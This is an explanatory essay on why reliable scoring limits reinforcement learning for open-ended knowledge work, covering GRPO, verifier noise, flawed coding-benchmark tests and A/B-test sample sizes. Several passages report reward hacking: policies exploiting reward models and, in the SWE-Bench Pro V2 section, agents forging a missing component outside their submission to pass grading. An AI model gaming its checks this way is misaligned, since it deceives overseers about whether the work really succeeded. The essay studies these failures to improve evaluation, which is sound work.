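# Scoring as the bottleneck in training AI for open-ended knowledge work

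## How scores train a model, and what the bottleneck claim says

A large language model is a program that continues text. In the first stage of building one, called pre-training, developers run the program on an enormous quantity of text, mostly from the web, and adjust its internal numbers so that it predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one) more accurately. Post-training is all the training that follows.

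After pre-training alone, a model has learned a lot but answers questions badly. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares how two models continued the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, with no post-training, gave George W. Bush's name, then went on to the governor of Florida, internet gambling law and a convention on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by post-training the same Llama model, stopped after giving Bush's name and the dates of his two terms.

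### Imitation and reinforcement

One way to turn the rambling model into the useful one is to fine-tune it on examples. Developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to imitate those answers by predicting them token by token, much as in pre-training. A person or another model has to write every answer. Each answer counts as good because it is in the collection, and nobody grades anything.

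In reinforcement learning, the model being trained (the policy) writes an answer, and a scorer gives that answer a number (the reward). Training then makes answers with high rewards more likely and answers with low rewards less likely.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning, describes fine-tuning on examples and reinforcement learning with one formula. In both methods, each training text has a weight that sets how strongly training pushes the model towards producing that text. In fine-tuning the weight is always 1, and the paper's comparison of methods lists no reward function. In reinforcement learning the weight depends on the reward and can be negative, which pushes the model away from its own bad work. Fine-tuning on good examples cannot do this directly.

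Imitation requires someone who can do the task, while reinforcement requires only a person or system that can tell a better attempt from a worse one. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025), the report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, argues that imitation also caps performance at the level of the human examples, and that people's written solutions often leave out the checking and second thoughts that a model could learn from. Reinforcement removes that cap, but what the model learns then depends on the score.

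### One training step

*DeepSeekMath* introduced a widely used way of turning scores into training, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The policy receives one prompt and writes a group of attempts at it, 16 in the case of DeepSeek-R1. The scorer gives each attempt a reward. The training software then compares each reward with the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

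Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely on similar prompts and those with a negative advantage less likely. Two safeguards keep the changes small. One limits how much a single update can improve the training objective by shifting an attempt's probability, and the other penalizes the model for drifting away from a reference copy.

Suppose the prompt asks for a memo on whether a regional grocer should buy a rival. The policy writes four drafts, and a scorer gives them 2, 4, 4 and 6. The mean is 4. The distances from the mean are −2, 0, 0 and 2; their squares average 2, and the square root of 2 is 1.41, which is the standard deviation. (Some software divides by three instead of four when it averages the squares. That shrinks the advantages a little and leaves their signs alone.)

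| Draft | Score | Advantage | Score with top and bottom swapped | Advantage after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | −1.41 | 6 | +1.41 |
| B | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| C | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| D | 6 | +1.41 | 2 | −1.41 |

With the honest grades, training pushes the policy towards draft D and away from draft A. Drafts B and C take as much work to grade as the others but affect the update only by helping to set the average. In this basic form, every token of draft D receives the same advantage, so training reinforces a foolish sentence in the best memo as strongly as its central argument.

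Only an attempt's score relative to the rest of its group matters, so a harsh grader and a lenient one who differ by a constant ten points produce identical training. But dividing by the standard deviation can make small differences in one group count as much as large differences in another. Scores of 3.9, 4, 4 and 4.1 yield exactly the same advantages as 2, 4, 4 and 6. If that tenth of a point reflects the grader's mood and not the memo, it still affects training as much as a real two-point difference in quality would. Lambert describes a variant of GRPO that drops the division because the division favours questions whose scores barely vary, but this variant gives less weight to questions where only one attempt in the group succeeds.

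If all four drafts receive a 4, every distance from the mean is zero, so the model learns nothing from them. The standard deviation is also zero, and because the formula divides by it, the software needs a rule for this case. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a study of reinforcement learning on exam questions from many subjects, sets all the normalised rewards to zero, on the ground that such questions are too hard or too easy for the current policy. Lambert reports that many developers of models for mathematics try to avoid the situation by first testing the starting model on each problem and keeping only those it solves between 20 and 80 per cent of the time. With memos, the problem arises if a grader gives every competent draft the same mark.

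Swapping the top and bottom grades is worse than not training at all, because the policy moves towards its worst draft and away from its best, as strongly as it moved the other way before. Ye and Benton (2026) give an approximate formula for this in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*. The change in true quality from one small training step is proportional to the average, across attempts, of true score times advantage. With accurate grades that average is (2 × −1.41 + 6 × 1.41) ÷ 4, or 1.41. With the swap it is −1.41. Another grader, whose errors are unrelated to quality, might give B a 6, C a 2 and the other two a 4. The average is then zero, so the policy changes but on balance gets no better.

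The formula holds only for small steps and under simplifying assumptions. In Ye and Benton's experiments, when the scores used in training correlated positively with the expert's scores, training sometimes raised the expert's scores and sometimes did not. So a scorer has to agree at least somewhat with true quality, but that may not be enough.

### Program, person or model

Anything that turns an attempt into a number can serve as the scorer. In practice it is a program, a person or another model.

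In Lambert's example, a user asks a model for the sum of all prime numbers below 20, and a few lines of code extract the final answer and compare it with 77. If the request is for a function that returns Fibonacci numbers, the code runs the function on inputs with known outputs. A verifiable reward is one that a program computes in this way, using an answer key, a test suite or a proof checker. Lambert and his co-authors coined the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" in *Tulu 3* (2024), where a correct answer earns a fixed reward and anything else earns zero. Lambert recalls that they first planned to call the rewards "ground truth" rewards, but a coding task can have many correct solutions, and a good test accepts all of them. A task can therefore be verifiable without having a single right answer, as long as a program can recognise the right ones.

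Lambert's contrasting example is a request to explain opportunity cost, where someone has to judge whether the explanation is clear, accurate, complete and helpful. People can do this, but they read slowly, so developers seldom put them inside the training loop. Instead, developers ask people to compare pairs of answers, and train a separate model, the reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. The standard version gives each answer a score and converts the difference between two scores into a probability. Equal scores mean people are equally likely to prefer either answer, a one-point lead means a 73 per cent chance that they prefer the higher-scoring one, and a two-point lead means an 88 per cent chance. The reward model then grades the policy's attempts much faster than people could. Developers can also skip the comparisons and prompt a general-purpose language model, called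 a model judge, to do the grading.

Learning from human feedback came first, and researchers developed it because some goals are hard to write down. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues trained programs to play Atari games using people's choices between short clips of play. From 2019 researchers applied the method to language models, first for summarizing and then for following instructions. OpenAI's InstructGPT set the pattern in 2022. OpenAI first trained it to imitate about 10,000 examples, then trained a reward model on comparisons of responses to 33,000 prompts, and finally used reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts. OpenAI trained ChatGPT in nearly the same way.

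Verifiable rewards became central in late 2024 and early 2025, with *Tulu 3*, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1. Rewarding a program for correct answers is, as Lambert remarks, close to the textbook definition of reinforcement learning, but the results were new. Guo and colleagues trained a first version, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, with no human-written solutions in post-training, and its accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. They kept reward models out of the reasoning tasks because they had seen policies learn to exploit such models during large-scale training. The field had developed reward models for goals that nobody could specify, yet it made its most celebrated advance on problems that didn't need them.

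### The claim, premise by premise

Guo and colleagues draw the moral themselves. They expect machines to surpass people at any task that a verifier can effectively evaluate, and they warn that where a reliable reward is hard to construct, writing being their example, the lack of feedback "may hinder progress". Spelled out, the argument has six premises, of which the last is really the conclusion:

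1. This kind of training needs many scores.
2. It improves only what the scores track.
3. Open-ended work, such as strategy memos, legal summaries and marketing campaigns, has no cheap objective scorer.
4. Experts cannot supply enough consistent scores.
5. Cheap substitutes for experts fail under strong optimisation, that is, when training pushes hard to raise the scores they give.
6. So open-ended work improves more slowly than work that a program can check.

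Training DeepSeek-R1-Zero took about 5.3 million scores. Each of the 10,400 training steps used 512 scores, one for each of 16 attempts at 32 questions. A person who graded one attempt a minute, eight hours a day, would need more than forty working years to produce that many. Some tasks need fewer. Ye and Benton trained models to write short stories and research plans, with a stronger model in the role of the expert, and got large gains from on the order of 100,000 scored attempts. They still call direct training on expert scores impractical, but needing about fifty times fewer scores makes a large difference to whether experts could keep up.

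DeepSeek's test results mostly support the second premise, but it is too strong as stated. When the company put an intermediate version of R1 through reinforcement learning aimed at reasoning, accuracy on the mathematics competition rose from 59.0 to 74.0 per cent. On two benchmarks meant to reflect what users prefer, one score rose from 50.1 to 55.8 and the other fell from 77.0 to 73.2. A later round of 1,700 steps added rewards from a preference model for the last 400, and scores on the same two benchmarks rose from 62.1 to 87.6 and from 75.6 to 92.3. The model improved at what the rewards measured, though the size of theVLater jump calls for some caution because DeepSeek built its preference data with a grading prompt from one of the two benchmarks, so the test resembled the scorer. Lambert also reports that gains from verifiable training carry over to some domains that the training never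 touched. "Mainly" would therefore be safer than "only" in the premise, and how much carries over to writing a memo is an open question.

Tasks differ in how easily they can be scored objectively. Even for exam questions, Su and colleagues found that rule-based checking could handle the answers to only 60.3 per cent of their mathematics problems and 45.4 per cent of questions across many subjects. They got round this by having a model compare each attempt with an expert's written answer. *Reinforcing General Reasoning Without Verifiers*, which names law, business and economics among the fields that rule-based checking does not naturally reach, drops the verifier and trains the policy to make the reference answer more probable. Both methods extend reinforcement learning well beyond arithmetic, but they still need a reference answer. An economics exam question has one, but a memo on whether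 to buy a rival grocer has none that would let every other good memo score well.

The bottleneck claim depends mostly on its premises about experts and cheaper substitutes, the two obvious ways around the missing answer key. If experts could grade enough drafts consistently, or if a model judge held up under prolonged training, its absence would be only a nuisance. DeepSeek used preference rewards only in the last 400 steps of its run because longer training against them risked teaching the policy to exploit the reward model. Those steps still came with large measured gains, which is a small piece of evidence that an imperfect scorer is useful.

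Even if all five premises hold, slower progress does not necessarily follow. Models can also get better at open-ended work through better pre-training, imitation of better examples, and skills that carry over from mathematics and code. The conclusion also requires that these other routes do not make up the difference, and only measuring progress can settle whether they do.

A bottleneck here means the input whose improvement would speed progress most, though progress can continue without it. Software engineering is an example from work that can be checked by tests. Guo and colleagues reported in early 2025 that R1 had improved little on its predecessor in this area, because the tests took so long to run that they had done little large-scale reinforcement learning on such tasks. They proposed running evaluations asynchronously, so that training would not have to wait for each result. In September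 2026, Lambert listed asynchronous training among the field's common practices and described coding agents as a key commercial use of reasoning models. It is hard to tell from outside how much of that change came from faster scoring. Software tests already existed, so developers only had to run them more efficiently, whereas for a strategy memo they would first have to find a test.

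## What makes a scorer cheap and objective

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), AI researcher Jason Wei generalizes from contrasts like the one between software and strategy memos. He proposes that the easier it is to verify solutions to a task, the easier it is to train AI to do the task. He also predicts that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify.

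Wei lists five properties that make a task verifiable: people agree on what a good solution is, checking one solution takes seconds, many solutions can be checked at once, the score tracks quality closely, and the score ranks solutions rather than only passing or failing them. A task can have only some of these properties, and what training loses depends on which are missing.

### The five properties

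Training has no fixed target when people disagree about what is good. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) proves that if people disagree about the right answers, no scorer that always gives the same verdict on the same answer can be perfectly accurate, because any verdict contradicts somebody. Using people's own scores doesn't solve this, since the same answer then earns different rewards from different people. If one partner in a consulting firm wants a memo to recommend a single course and another wants it to lay out three, their scores push the policy toward one format and then the other. The policy can still learn what both partners want, such as correct figures.

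A scorer's speed is how long one check takes, and its scalability is how many checks can run side by side. If each of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 10,400 training steps had waited an hour for its scores, the waiting would have taken more than fourteen months, even with 512 graders working in parallel. A scorer that needed only five seconds but handled one attempt at a time would have added about 43 minutes to each step, or ten months in all. Wei considers the pace of iteration the main reason verifiability matters, because neural networks learn through many small updates and that pace largely determines how fast they progress. Asynchronous training reduces the time lost to waiting, but the policy then learns from attempts by an older version of itself.

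Noise has a simple formula, at least for a scorer that only passes or fails. Such a scorer can make two mistakes: it can accept a wrong answer (a false positive) or reject a right one (a false negative). Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, show that if these mistakes strike at random, the average gap in reward between right and wrong answers shrinks to

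J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports error rates for two scorers on a mathematics benchmark. A rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4 per cent of right ones, so its J is about 0.90. A language model acting as judge accepted 33.6 per cent of wrong answers and rejected 16.2 per cent of right ones, so its J is 0.50. When J is zero, the scores carry no information about correctness, and when it is negative, training favours wrong answers. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) concludes that noise mostly slows training as long as J is positive, and that more computing can largely make up for it, but not when J is zero or negative.

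Policies can tolerate a surprising amount of random noise in their rewards. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers reversed the rewards on 40 per cent of questions, and the model still improved from 4.8 to 72.0 per cent on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.9 per cent with clean rewards. But a different model collapsed when they reversed only 30 per cent. The formula also fails when the errors follow a pattern that the policy can learn. In an experiment in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), researchers made a checker for arithmetic problems reward wrong answers that contained the word "python". Accuracy ended at 0.6 per cent, compared with 85.6 per cent with a sound checker. The paper concludes that overall error rates, including J, poorly predict how such mistakes affect training.

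Low noise in Wei's sense therefore requires both reliability and validity. A scorer is reliable if repeated or independent grades of the same work agree, and valid if the grade measures the quality it is meant to measure. The checker with the "python" flaw was perfectly reliable but not valid.

The last property, a graded reward, matters most on hard tasks. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, about 98 per cent of groups of 16 attempts will contain no success, and under pass/fail scoring the model learns nothing from them. A graded score would show which attempt came closest. Wei concedes that most benchmarks lack this property and suggests averaging pass/fail results over many problems. That gives a smooth measure of a model's ability, but it doesn't help with a single very hard problem. Still, the results in mathematics show that developers can do without graded rewards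 if they choose problems of medium difficulty.

Wei's example of a task with all five properties is finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven hexagons of side one. A program can immediately check whether a proposed packing fits, and a smaller outer hexagon scores better. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that generates candidate solutions, scores them and builds on the best, works on problems of this kind.

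### Producing and checking

The law rests on what Wei calls the asymmetry of verification: some tasks are much easier to check than to do. Solving a sudoku means trying many candidates, while checking a filled grid only requires reading its rows, columns and boxes. The same is true of questions whose answers are scattered across the web. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) compared the number of tool calls models needed to find an answer with the number needed to check one. Checking took fewer calls on most of these tasks, and the gap widened as the questions got harder.

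For other tasks, checking an answer takes about as much effort as producing it. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers usually means adding them again. Sometimes checking is harder. Fact-checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it. Proposing a diet of bison and broccoli takes a few seconds, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

A single piece of work can have some parts that are easy to check and others that are hard. Wei counts a website like Instagram among the easy cases, because it takes a team years to build but any layperson can quickly see whether it works. A layperson can see whether the buttons and photographs work, but not whether the site leaks passwords.

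When checking takes a lot of work, someone can often do that work once, in advance, and a program can reuse it for millions of attempts. An answer key makes any competition problem trivial to mark, and with a thorough set of test cases, nobody has to read the code. *Rethinking Verifiability* calls such material "privileged information" because the scorer has it and the policy does not. The essay argues that without the key, checking the answer to a competition problem is almost as hard as solving the problem, since a final number alone gives the checker little to go on. Mathematics is therefore considered easy to check in large part because people had already solved the problems and written down the answers.

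Preparation sometimes removes only part of the work of scoring. Wei's example is the request "Name a Dutch soccer player". A list of famous players speeds up scoring, but someone still has to look up any answer that isn't on it.

### How good a law it is

Wei's main evidence is that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them so far. He also observes that virtually all popular benchmarks of the past ten years had the first four properties, and that one without them would struggle to become popular. This weakens his evidence, because if researchers adopt only benchmarks that are easy to check, there are few hard-to-check tasks for comparison. AI might have improved just as fast at writing memos, with no popular benchmark to measure it. Researchers also work hardest on the problems they can measure, so their attention could explain some of the progress that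 Wei attributes to verifiability.

The law's wording is also loose. Wei says that ease of training is "proportional" to verifiability, but he gives no unit for either. His prediction covers only tasks that are "possible to solve", so a defender can explain away any failure by calling the task impossible. It is best to treat the law as an observation with a plausible mechanism behind it.

A rising score on a checkable task does not prove that the checking caused the rise. Gupta and Joshi describe an answer checker that was far more accurate than the standard one, yet training with it raised scores by only 0.8 points more. One mathematics model gained 21.4 points on a benchmark from random rewards, compared with 29.1 from correct ones. Models from two other families improved little or got worse under random rewards, and most of the first model's gain disappeared on a newer competition. Researchers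 still disagree about the cause, but one explanation is that the first model had already seen the benchmark's problems.

A more basic objection is that checking is not always easier than producing. The belief that it is owes much to computer science, particularly to a class of problems called NP. But NP consists, roughly, of the problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, so checking is easy there by definition. Outside NP, checking can be harder than producing. For example, anyone can write a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops running, because even an empty program does. Yet no procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether it halts.

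The reply is that nobody needs to judge every possible program. A customer who asks for a program that halts, and gets one too tangled to understand, can reject it and ask for a plainer one. Similarly, a customer who wants a pile of sand more than six inches tall and gets one of 6.0000001 inches doesn't need a finer ruler, because he can ask for more sand.

This works only if the customer notices that the case is doubtful. When something has optimised the work to pass inspection, the dangerous cases are those that look fine. Defenders of the asymmetry answer that a second inspector can hunt for flaws, and that a flaw is usually easy to confirm once someone points to it. For example, it may be very hard to tell whether a program has a security hole, but a correct report of one is easy to verify. That is a good reason to employ critics, but confirming and fixing the holes they report doesn't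 show that none remain.

Reinforcement learning is such an optimiser, because it makes any output that passes more likely, regardless of why it passed. In training, the equivalent of sending work back is a strict scorer that rejects anything unclear. It will also reject some good work, but that often does less damage than accepting bad work. *Rate or Fate?* found this pattern on programming tasks when it compared scorers with the same J. With J at 0.3, training finished at 16.0 when most of the errors were wrongful rejections, 14.6 when most were wrongful acceptances, and 20.8 with no errors. The difference between the two kinds of error was modest, and smaller than the loss from either.

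### Flawed tests in coding benchmarks

Code is the standard example of work that a program can score. SWE-bench, released in 2023, gives a model a real problem report from an open-source Python project and the code as it stood at the time, and the model must produce a fix. The fix counts as correct if it passes two sets of hidden tests. One set fails on the old code and passes once the problem is fixed, and the other checks that the fix has broken nothing else. Some of these tests were unfair, so in 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems, three to each, and published the 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified.

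Eighteen months later, OpenAI audited 138 problems from the set that its model o3 had not solved consistently over 64 runs (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or the description in 59.4 per cent of cases. In 35.5 per cent, the tests required implementation details that a correct fix didn't need. For example, one problem was to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints, and the tests tried to import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions. A programmer who solved the problem but gave the function another name would fail. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description, and the remaining 5.1 per cent had other faults.

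The 59.4 per cent figure does not estimate the rate for the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked problems that a strong model kept failing. It amounts to about 82 problems, or roughly one in six of the 500, which is still a lot given that three engineers had already screened each problem.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. A day later, a LessWrong forum post, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* (2026), reported an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks from it. Many of the tests were too lenient. One task was to let users register with an invitation but no email address, yet every test supplied an email address. In another case, the project's developers had written an "is not one of" operator that behaved like "is one of", then later fixed it. The benchmark kept the tests from before the fix, so only a wrong solution could pass.

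By July OpenAI had reached a similar view. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimates that about 30 per cent of the 731 public tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks, which AI agents then investigated under a researcher's supervision, judging 200 of them broken (27.4 per cent of the benchmark). A separate team of engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 broken (34.1 per cent). The two groups differed most over tests that check too little, which the engineers named as the main fault more than twice as often as the agents did, so the fairness of a test suite is also partly a matter of judgement.

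The best models' pass rate on these tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. If 30 per cent of the tasks are broken, the leading model must have passed broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the benchmark. Some of those passes must reflect lenient tests, lucky guesses or memory. But the flaws alone can't explain a rise of 57 points, so the tests were measuring some real ability.

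Repairing the benchmark took considerable labour. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, call a task valid if every solution that satisfies the instructions passes and every other solution fails. By that standard they repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours ruling on the 200 tasks that the last round of automated audits had flagged, or about two hours a task, and for every instruction they rewrote on the strength of a flag, a second engineer had to solve the task from the new text alone. On the 642 tasks that remain, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 fails only four. (The original fixes have long been public, so it may remember some of them.)

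The repair also produced evidence for both sides of the argument about optimised work. Some agents that could not download a component they needed forged a version of it outside the files they submitted, and the old grading procedure would have passed them. Dan and colleagues easily blocked this cheat by grading each submission in a clean copy of the system, but someone had to notice it first.

Tests that are too strict reject fixes that would otherwise pass, and this effect can be measured. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) took failed fixes for SWE-bench Verified, loosened the one suspect requirement in the tests of each flagged task, and graded the fixes again. In two versions of the experiment, 72 and 64 per cent now passed, compared with 32 per cent on tasks without a flag. Many of the fixes belong to the same task, so the percentages are based on fewer independent cases than there are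 fixes. Even fair tests leave out some requirements. Each task in *SWE-Gate* (2026) comes with a sample fix that passes the functional tests but breaks a requirement that a human reviewer would impose.

A test suite that falls far short of objective can still be useful for training, however. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied policies trained on weak tests that let some incorrect programs through. In three model families, the share of such programs did not grow during training. The tests still distinguished correct programs from incorrect ones on average, and J stayed well above zero.

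Proof checkers are stricter, but they also miss some errors. Lean can certify that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement captures the intended problem. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit that reported thousands of faults in five benchmarks, including statements so empty that they made the task trivial and others that nobody could prove. Human experts can weigh things that no test covers, but they are slow and often disagree. In its February audit, OpenAI recommends having trained reviewers judge solutions as a whole, as they do in its GDPval benchmark of professional work, but acknowledges that this is "resource-intensive". Model judges are quick, but they make more mistakes that a policy can learn to exploit.

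These are rough grades on Wei's five properties, for a proof checker and a test suite that someone has already supplied with a formal statement or with tests:

| Property | Proof checker | Test suite | Expert reader | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed truth | High, once people accept the formal statement | Fairly high, but tests can ask for too much or too little | Varies with the task; often low for open-ended work | No higher than among the people whose standards it applies |
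| Speed | Usually seconds | Seconds to many minutes | Minutes to hours | Seconds |
| Scalability | High | High, with enough machines | Low | High |
| Low noise | Very high for the proof, lower for the match with the intended problem | Moderate to high | Moderate, with disagreement between readers | Moderate at best, with exploitable errors |
| Graded reward | No: valid or invalid | Partly: the share of tests passed | Yes: marks or rankings | Yes: marks or rankings |

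## Why memos, legal summaries and campaigns have no answer key

Open-ended work has no equivalent of a test suite or a formal statement to prove, and it isn't obvious that anyone could write one.

Suppose the regional grocer decides against buying its rival and considers opening stores in a neighbouring country instead. It wants a memo on whether and how to enter that market, a two-page summary of the 90-page lease for its warehouse, and an advertising campaign for the opening. A language model can draft all three. A program can easily check some qualities of each draft, others need a prepared reader, and the rest are a matter of judgement.

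| Task | A program can check | A prepared reader can check | Judgement remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market-entry memo | Whether the sums add up and the cited reports exist | Whether it covers import rules, local rivals and the cost of pulling out | Which problem matters most, and whether the advice suits this owner |
| Contract summary | Whether dates, amounts and clause numbers match the lease, and whether it fits two pages | Whether it mentions the renewal terms, the penalty for leaving early and other key clauses | How much space each clause deserves, and what this client can do without |
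| Campaign | Whether prices are right, texts fit the character limit and the compulsory wording is there | Whether it follows the brief and names the opening date | Whether it persuades, and whether the tone fits the firm |

A prepared reader is a person or model with the source documents and a list of what to look for. Making the list can be much of the work. For example, the hardest part of summarizing a lease for a grocer is working out which dozen clauses matter to them.

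Developers already train on the parts they can check. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes thousands of simulated workplaces where the model handles documents and produces finished files. Code checks facts with a definite answer, such as the values in a database or the format of a file, and language models check the more open-ended content, one yes-or-no item at a time. The developers also wrote solutions that look correct but don't do the job, to see whether the scorer would catch them.

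How far this can go depends on how much of a task fits into the first two columns. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) rates occupational tasks by how feasible it would be to train a model on them with reinforcement learning. Its rating instructions count subjective tasks as feasible "if they can be decomposed into verifiable criteria", a premise the index does not test. The grocer's memo has trouble meeting that condition because it can have correct sums and cover every topic on the list but still give bad advice.

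### What stands in the way of a key

One obstacle is that many different outputs are acceptable. Three good consultants might advise the grocer to open its own stores, to supply a local chain, or to wait a year. Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward*, count this variety among the reasons open-ended tasks are hard to score. Variety alone would not prevent scoring, because programs that sort a list can be written in many ways and still be checked against the same sorted list. Good memos have no common result that a program could look for.

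Developers can limit the range of possible answers by supplying a set of options. *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (2025) turns open-ended training material into multiple-choice questions, which a program can mark exactly. But someone or something must first decide which option is best. Recognising the best of several memos is also a different skill from writing one, though practising it may help with writing.

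Criteria also trade off against each other. A fuller summary of the lease is longer, and a memo that admits every doubt may fail to persuade. To combine the criteria into one reward, someone has to decide how much brevity a given amount of completeness is worth. Jin and colleagues, who train a model to build web applications, handle a similar problem by ranking the criteria. An application that fails to run scores at most 0.1, and one that runs scores more than 0.2 however many of its features are wrong. This ranking is easy to defend because an application that doesn't run is useless. Ranking candour against persuasiveness in a memo is much harder.

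A legal summary can deserve different grades depending on who is reading it. The rating form in *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* (2025) includes a 1-to-7 scale for how well a summary of a court opinion covers the key legal arguments, and a question about whether the summary seems particularly favourable to one party, such as a defendant whose attorney might be using it. An attorney preparing a case may want that tilt, but a judge who needs a neutral account would consider it a fault.

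The grader may also lack context. Perhaps the grocer's owner nearly lost the firm to a bank loan ten years ago and will never borrow again. His usual consultant knows this, but a grader with only the request and the accounts may give high marks to a plan that depends on debt. *WorkGenesis* (2026), which builds practice tasks for AI agents out of real documents, treats each task as a request, a set of reference files and a rubric (a list of grading criteria). All three must agree, or training could reward a model for meeting a criterion the request never implied. This rule makes the grading fair to the model, but the grade then leaves out anything about the client that nobody wrote down.

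### Omissions

Omissions are harder to see than errors. A checker can catch a wrong rent figure by comparing it with the contract. But if the summary says that the grocer may leave after five years and omits the requirement to give eighteen months' notice, every sentence in the summary is true. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) write in *COVERAGE-TRACE* that missing information "leaves no output span to inspect". A checker has to go through the contract fact by fact and decide what the summary should have included.

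In one case from *TriBench-Ko* (2026), a benchmark of risks in court work, a model missed such a gap. The Korean Supreme Court had declared a contract void because the plaintiff lacked the capacity to decide. A summary of the opinion stated that holding correctly but left out the lower court's reasoning and the Supreme Court's answer to it. The experts rejected the summary because it omitted legally essential material, but Qwen3.5-9B, a small language model, accepted it. One case with one small model can't establish how common this mistake is, but it is easy to make when a summary contains nothing false.

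*OmitEHR* (2026), a study of hospital summaries, separates the question of whether a sentence in the patient's notes belongs in the summary from the question of whether the summary contains it. A model can answer the second question by comparing texts. To answer the first, the researchers use old summaries to estimate how likely a clinician would be to include the information. A law firm's old contract summaries could likewise provide a good guide to what lawyers usually include, but the clause that ruins the grocer may be an unusual one, such as a ban on storing alcohol in the warehouse.

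Karkehabadi and colleagues concentrate on the second question. They replace a fact in the source with a plausible alternative (for the lease, six months' notice instead of eighteen) and leave the summary as it was. They measure how much this changes the probability that a language model assigns to the summary. A large shift in probability suggests that the summary depends on that fact. They found the signal useful in tests on 80 pairs of meeting summaries. In each pair, one summary covered a fact and the other omitted it. They warn, however, that the signal also depends on the summary's wording. Someone also still has to choose which facts to test.

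There is also little expert evidence on how well automatic measures capture the quality of legal summaries. *A Comprehensive Survey on Legal Summarization* (2025) reports that only 9 per cent of the studies in which people evaluated summaries used legal experts, and that no sample used to check the measures exceeded 50.

### Customers as scorers

Developers could wait and score the work by its results instead of asking a reader to grade it. This looks most promising for campaigns, because people who see an advertisement either buy something or don't, and nobody has to define what makes an advertisement good.

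The trouble is that most people don't buy, whichever version they see. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022), in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, give a standard formula for the number of people who should see each of two versions:

n = 16σ² ÷ δ²

Here σ² is the variance of the outcome and δ is the smallest difference the test should detect. With n people per version, a test at the usual 5 per cent significance level will detect a true difference of δ 80 per cent of the time. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability p, the variance is p × (1 − p).

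Suppose 2.0 per cent of the people who see the grocer's current advertisement place an order, and a better one would raise this conversion rate to 2.2 per cent. A tenth more orders from the same audience would be a good result for a change of wording. The number of people needed for each version is

16 × 0.02 × 0.98 ÷ 0.002² = 78,400

A group of 16 attempts at one prompt would need about 1.25 million people. At the same rate, the roughly 100,000 scored attempts in Ye and Benton's experiments would need 7.8 billion, close to the world's population.

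However, training does not need that much certainty about each attempt. If only 1,000 people saw each version, the better advertisement would still get more orders about six times in ten and fewer a little over a third of the time, with occasional ties. Such scores are very noisy but right more often than wrong, and training can average over many of them. The 78,400 figure is for a reliable verdict on one pair of advertisements. A developer can use fewer viewers per comparison, but will then need many more comparisons.

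Small tests can also mislead badly. Kohavi and colleagues discuss a published test in which 3 of 82 visitors responded to one web page and 12 of 75 to another, which the publisher called a 337 per cent improvement. By their formula, detecting a 10 per cent improvement on that page would take 41,642 visitors per version. A test with about 80 per version has a 3 per cent chance of detecting it. They cite work showing that when this chance is below 10 per cent, a statistically significant result points the wrong way almost half the time. They also report that only 8 to 33 per cent of the changes tested at several large internet companies, from Airbnb's search team to Microsoft, were improvements. Many of the new drafts a model produces in training may therefore be no better than the old ones, and most of the difference in their scores would be luck.

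Measuring sales in money is harder still, because a few customers spend a lot and most spend nothing. Lewis and Rao (2015) analysed 25 large advertising experiments, most of which reached millions of customers. The standard deviation of spending per person was often ten times the average. With that much variation, the formula requires 640,000 people per version to detect a 5 per cent rise in sales. The experiments' median confidence interval for the return on advertising was more than 100 percentage points wide. According to a World Bank blog post on an earlier version of the study, only 3 of the 25 experiments were precise enough to distinguish a campaign that broke even from one that returned 50 per cent.

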